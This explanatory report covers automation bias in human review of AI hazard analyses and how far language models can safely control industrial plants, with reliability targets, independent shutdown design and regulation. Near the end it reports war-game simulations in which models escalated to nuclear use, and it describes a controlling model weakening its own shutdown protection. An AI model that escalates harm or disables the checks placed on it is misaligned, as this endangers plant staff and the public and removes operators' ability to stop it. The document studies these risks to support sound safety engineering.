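Nuclear risk assessment seems well protected against automation bias because reviews take months, several people check the work, and they have to give written reasons. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, accepts that these are real advantages but argues that slow work brings other problems.

Habit can make human review less reliable. If a review tool is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who checks every finding will confirm about 19 for each error. After months of this, the reviewer may check less carefully and begin to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Staff who rarely review without the tool may also lose the skill to detect its mistakes.

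Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumes that somebody else has checked. Intending to resist a false alert isn't always enough either. In one flight-simulator study, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they wouldn't.

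An organisation's training can make the problem worse. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted their system's automatic classification of targets and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A later analysis blamed training that put too little emphasis on checking the classification independently.

These examples come from faster work with older technology. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation, where AI is not yet widely used, and presents the paper as a warning about what could go wrong.

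### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Stein recommends that for findings that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer should form a judgement before seeing the AI's output. The recommendation follows directly from the theory, but Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from this approach in diagnosis. An independent first judgement should help most in a hazard analysis where the model makes serious omissions, but nobody has yet compared judging first with seeing the AI's output first in that setting.

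There is better evidence for drawing attention to disagreements. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians in China diagnose ten cases, then showed them advice from GPT-5.2 and let them revise their answers. Four groups of 24 received different messages about who was responsible:

| Message | Final answers correct |
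|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminder group did significantly better than the group with no message. Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no difference. Stein cites earlier research in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, but a statement on a screen may not create that feeling. These were exam-style cases in an online experiment, and physicians might ignore the reminders if they saw them every day. A reminder also can't appear when the person and the model make the same mistake, so it doesn't protect against a hazard missing from both lists.

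Warnings about the model's reliability can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined the ratings of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models had a good chance of detecting the errors because the researchers had inserted them, but a mistake that all the models shared would get a green light.

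Other measures are untested with language models. Stein suggests recording how often reviewers change or reject the AI's findings. A falling rate could be an early sign that reviewers have stopped checking, but it could also mean the model has improved.

Reserving time to look for hazards that are not on the list would counter two of Siddique's mechanisms, attention and time pressure. The STPA software by Tetteh and colleagues encourages this by prompting the engineer after each stage to consider what to add, remove or expand. The software also lists areas where it may have missed hazards, which could be useful but may steer the engineer towards areas the model has already identified. Zafar (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, proposes training engineers and checking the model's output, and notes that these measures still need testing in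 practice.

Planting errors in the model's advice would show whether human review works at a particular site. Stein recommends not telling the reviewers which errors were planted. If reviewers caught all of 30 planted errors, the rule of three would put the share they miss below about 10%, though only for errors of that kind. In aviation, training with deliberate automation failures has reduced automation bias but not eliminated it.

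Some of the planted errors should be omissions. A depot could delete known hazards from a model's draft and count how many the engineers put back. Based on the figures at the start of this section, engineers who restored fewer than 57% of them would do better to write the analysis themselves. Engineers who know a test is under way will probably search harder, so the depot would need to mix these drafts in with ordinary work. It would also need to restore any hazards still missing before anyone relied on the analysis.

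## What changes when a model controls a system?

An engineer who disagrees with a model's hazard list can cross out the bad entries before they affect anything. If the model can open and close valves itself, people discover its mistakes only after they have affected the plant. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how fast the harm develops, who can stop it and whether anyone can reverse it.

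### From offline analysis to unrestricted control

There are several steps between giving advice and running a plant. At a fuel depot they might look like this:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can stop an error | How quickly | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | The model reviews last year's gauge faults | Engineers and auditors | Days to years | Usually, because the plant hasn't changed yet |
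| Live advice | The model warns that a gauge looks stuck | The supervisor | Minutes | Only if the supervisor notices before petrol escapes |
| Proposals a person approves | The model prepares a command to switch tanks, and the supervisor confirms it | The supervisor | Seconds to minutes | Yes before approval, but perhaps not afterwards |
| Action within fixed limits | The model adjusts the flow, and separate equipment blocks rates above a maximum | The equipment, then the supervisor | At once for the equipment, later for people | Usually, if engineers chose the limits well |
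| Unrestricted control | The model can operate any valve and change the alarm settings | Possibly nobody | Possibly too late | Not after an explosion |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 uses a similar scale, from software that helps people decide to machines that decide without human intervention.

Errors in offline analysis can still do serious damage. A probability estimate that is ten times too low could leave a depot without a safeguard for years. But engineers have those years to find the mistake, whereas they may have only minutes if a model controlling a tank lets it overfill.

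A model's authority depends on what the software lets it do. A model with the password for the valves can control them, even if it is called a "decision-support tool". CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the control network to AI systems, so that the systems don't need lasting access to the network. Authority can also vary by action. For example, a depot might let a model stop a delivery by itself but require a supervisor's approval to restart it.

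### When live advice amounts to control

A supervisor can only catch a bad recommendation if there is enough time:

Time to notice + time to check + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a model predicts that a tank will overflow in 10 minutes and recommends switching the delivery to a second tank. Measuring the second tank's level by hand takes 15 minutes, so the supervisor has to accept or reject the recommendation without checking it. In practice, the model's output determines the decision. If the second tank is actually the full one, switching to it causes the overflow. The pipeline flow shortly before the Buncefield explosion was 900 cubic metres an hour, a rate at which 15 cubic metres would spill every minute.

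A heavy workload has the same effect. A supervisor who has to approve 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift has at most one minute for each. Automation bias makes the supervisor more likely to approve many of them unread. If the model also chooses which readings to display, the supervisor is judging its advice by evidence that the model selected.

The depot can give the supervisor back some real choice by providing a safe option that needs no checking, such as stopping the delivery. It can also show an independent gauge beside the model's advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses.

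### How reliable would a controller have to be?

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets failure-rate targets in four bands called safety integrity levels. It has one set of targets for protection that acts only when something goes wrong, no more than once a year, and another for systems that act more often than that or run continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
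|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Level 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 identical copies at once would cut that to 34 years, but testing would have to start again for each new version of the model.

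In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. By their rule of thumb, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing, if there is no other evidence about it.

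Engineers normally add other kinds of evidence. They can inspect a short shutdown program line by line, and sometimes prove mathematically that it does what they intended. Nobody can yet do this for a language model with billions of parameters. Simulators can run faster than real time, but they cover only the conditions their designers included.

Testing for the lowest band is feasible. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 34 depots could accumulate in a year if their conditions were similar enough. Under the standard, the owner of an ordinary controller that doesn't meet the requirements for safety systems already can't claim that it fails dangerously less than about once every 100,000 hours (11 years).

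### Independent protection around an unreliable controller

Engineers don't rely on ordinary controllers for safety, so they add a separate protection system. This system is usually much simpler, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading passes a fixed limit. At Buncefield, the backup switch on Tank 912 was supposed to do this.

Let d be the number of times a year that the controller creates a dangerous situation, which engineers call a demand. Let p be the chance that the shutdown fails by itself, and c the share of demands in which the original fault also disables the shutdown. Then

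Accidents per year = d × [c + (1 − c) × p]

| Demands per year | Demands that also disable the shutdown | Chance that the shutdown fails by itself | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 10 | None | 1 in 1,000 | 100 years |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 years |
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 years |
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 years |

If a language model controlling a plant makes one dangerous mistake a year, and the shutdown system fails to stop 1 in 1,000 such mistakes, the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years. Nobody then needs to show that the model is nearly perfect. But if 5% of those mistakes also disable the shutdown system, accidents happen about once in 20 years, and making the shutdown system ten times more reliable hardly helps.

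A model that controls a system and the shutdown that protects it can fail together in several ways. They may read the same sensor, as the three ordinary alarms at Buncefield did. The model may be able to change the shutdown's settings, or may advise staff to switch it off for maintenance. An attacker who takes over the model may reach the shutdown through the same network. Testing would take about 3,000 demands to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 also disable the shutdown, so engineers have to rely mainly on separation. The shutdown needs its own sensor, logic and valve, and the model must have no way to send it commands.

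The depot should also limit how often the model can create dangerous situations. If it switches the model off after every emergency shutdown until engineers find the cause, a faulty model can't create ten in a week.

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) recommend layered defences, fail-safe design and other engineering methods that don't require a probability for each failure. They argue that these methods suit systems built on language models because there is little data on how often such systems fail, though numerical methods may become more cost-effective as data accumulate. The lack of data also makes it hard to know how many layers are enough.

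This approach works best where a safe state exists and engineers can describe danger with a simple limit. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a depot can stop a delivery. A level switch also doesn't protect against a leaking pipe.

### A language model at the controls of a simulated reactor

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to change the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. The model has 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Given the starting power and a target, it wrote six numbers, which set the position, timing and speed for each of two groups of control rods. These rods absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. A physics simulator then carried out the command and calculated the final power.

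After training on 100,000 simulated examples, the model came within 5% of the target in 1,947 of 2,000 runs and within 10% in all of them. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it would miss by more than 10% in fewer than about 1 in 670 runs, provided that later tasks resemble those in the test. A version trained on only 1,000 examples missed by more than 10% in 771 runs.

The model failed in 53 runs, and in 52 of them it had moved both groups of rods at the same time. It succeeded in only 23 of the 75 runs where it did this, a weakness that is not visible in its overall success rate of 97.4%. A plant could avoid much of the problem by blocking such commands. The paper also puts the worst error at under 2%, which can't be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5%.

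Lee and colleagues trained another version on two starting arrangements of the rods, the usual one and its mirror image. Its results show how much reliability can depend on the state of the plant:

| Model and starting arrangement | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, usual arrangement | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% | Under 10% |
| Second model, usual arrangement | 67.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
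| Second model, mirrored arrangement | 58.4% | 90.3% | 98.2% | 21.2% |

The second model had trained on both arrangements, but it was off by more than 10% in about 36 of 2,000 runs with the mirrored arrangement. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulated reactor's geometry, which makes fine control harder in that arrangement.

The task was also much simpler than running a reactor. The model gave one command per run and received no feedback, whereas a real controller keeps measuring the power and correcting it. Two simple proportional controllers succeeded in 40.7% and 75.8% of runs, but they also had to work without feedback. The researchers name stronger conventional methods but did not test them. The runs included no broken sensors or jammed rods. Lee and colleagues distinguish reliability on these tasks from safety, and propose using the model as one component of a system with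 separate monitoring and protection.

### How much risk does a model take?

Two models can assign a danger the same 10% probability and still act differently. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this difference in six models and 100 people. Each flew a simulated drone through hidden winds and obstacles, decided how urgently fictional patients needed care, and divided money among investments of low, medium and high volatility.

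In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the decisions to a five-point scale, where 1 was the most cautious and 5 the boldest, and estimated the average decision E(x) at each level of perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then calculated

Risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

which is the average boldness over all levels of perceived danger.

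Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other rankings, which was not statistically significant. Testing Grok 4 only on investments would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of how cautious it would be with a drone.

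The drone results are also harder to interpret than the others. Participants rated the danger after the flight, so a bad flight could have influenced the rating. The researchers treated frequent sideways corrections as a sign of caution, but a model might also make them because it navigates poorly.

Some models were inconsistent even within one task. When Grok 4 perceived similar levels of risk in the patients, it chose its most common urgency category only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's. If many organisations used these models, they might all take similar risks at the same time.

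Ouyang and Yun studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompts did not remove the added caution. An update that seems unrelated to a plant could therefore change how readily a model shuts it down. People may not notice the change. The engineer Jing Du, interviewed about the University of Florida research, said that experts who read records of models' decisions often misjudged how much risk the models took (gHale, 2026, *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*).

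An organisation can avoid part of this problem by asking the model for a probability and leaving the decision to a fixed rule, such as an alarm threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. The model's risk preference then matters only if it affects the probability.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in 14-turn simulations. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight fictional nations and chose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of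 21 games.

These results are weak evidence of how often a model would start a war in reality. The scenarios were dramatic, nobody could be hurt, and a model may treat such a prompt as a request for an exciting story. Human players can also be more aggressive in war games than they would be in office. The simulations are better evidence that measured advice in conversation doesn't guarantee restraint in command.

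### The case for more autonomy

People often react too slowly, and they make mistakes. At Buncefield, nobody noticed the frozen reading in time, but a working backup switch could have closed the valves without anyone's approval. Power grids and car brakes also depend on equipment that reacts faster than a person can.

Requiring human approval can also block good decisions, as when staff at the Kenyan clinics disregarded sound advice. Lee and colleagues mention another reason for giving a model control, which is that small reactors in remote places would have few staff.

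A model should therefore be compared with the people and equipment it would replace. Suppose a tank comes close to overflowing once a year, and an overflow costs $1 million. A supervisor reacts too late 10% of the time, and a model that can close the valve itself does so 2% of the time. The model reduces the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000 a year. If each needless stoppage costs $20,000, the model is worth using if it causes fewer than four more needless stoppages a year than the supervisor does.

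The argument for model control is strongest for actions that make the plant safer and are easy to reverse. If a model wrongly stops a delivery, the depot loses money and restarts the flow. A single mistake in opening a valve or silencing an alarm may be irreversible. Stopping can also do harm, for example if a power station shuts down during a shortage, so engineers need to test the safe action as well as the model that triggers it.

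As with alarms, a language model has to outperform simpler automation, such as a float switch that closes a valve within seconds. A model has the most to offer in decisions such as those that depend on written reports, but its failure rate in these decisions is hard to test.

### Laws and official advice

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use these systems must ensure that the people overseeing them are competent to do so (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not specifically list petrol storage.

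These requirements are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, have until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

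A system in use before its deadline falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision covers public authorities. A private electricity company that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption may also discourage the company from making safety improvements large enough to bring the system under the Act.

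The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary but more specific to industrial plants. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They recommend setting performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and explaining in emergency plans how to bypass a failed AI system. The agencies do not oppose all automatic AI, and they describe small predictive models that already run on local controllers, for example to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state.

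Sector regulators mostly fit AI into their existing safety rules. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects employers to control the risks of AI as they would any other workplace risk. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works with them as a team, and more advanced automation. It expects more evidence as the AI gains authority. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct software faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

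Regulators also have limited information about how companies use AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to find out where AI is used in sectors such as energy and water, how dependent operators have become on it, and how well they could recover from a failure. There is no widely adopted method for assessing these things.

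In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to stop. They also point out that AI helps to manage the power grid while data centres need power, so a failure in one could worsen a failure in the other. A depot whose model runs in a distant data centre should therefore check that its shutdown works without a network connection or mains power.

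Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene as AI replaces human workers, and they want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too expensive. Replacing workers would also weaken the usual backup plan of returning to manual control, which works only if enough people still know how to run the plant. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes paying for a reserve of trained workers who would take part in drills and renew their qualifications regularly. It gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that few people now learn. When unemployment claims surged at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, US states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep their benefit systems running.
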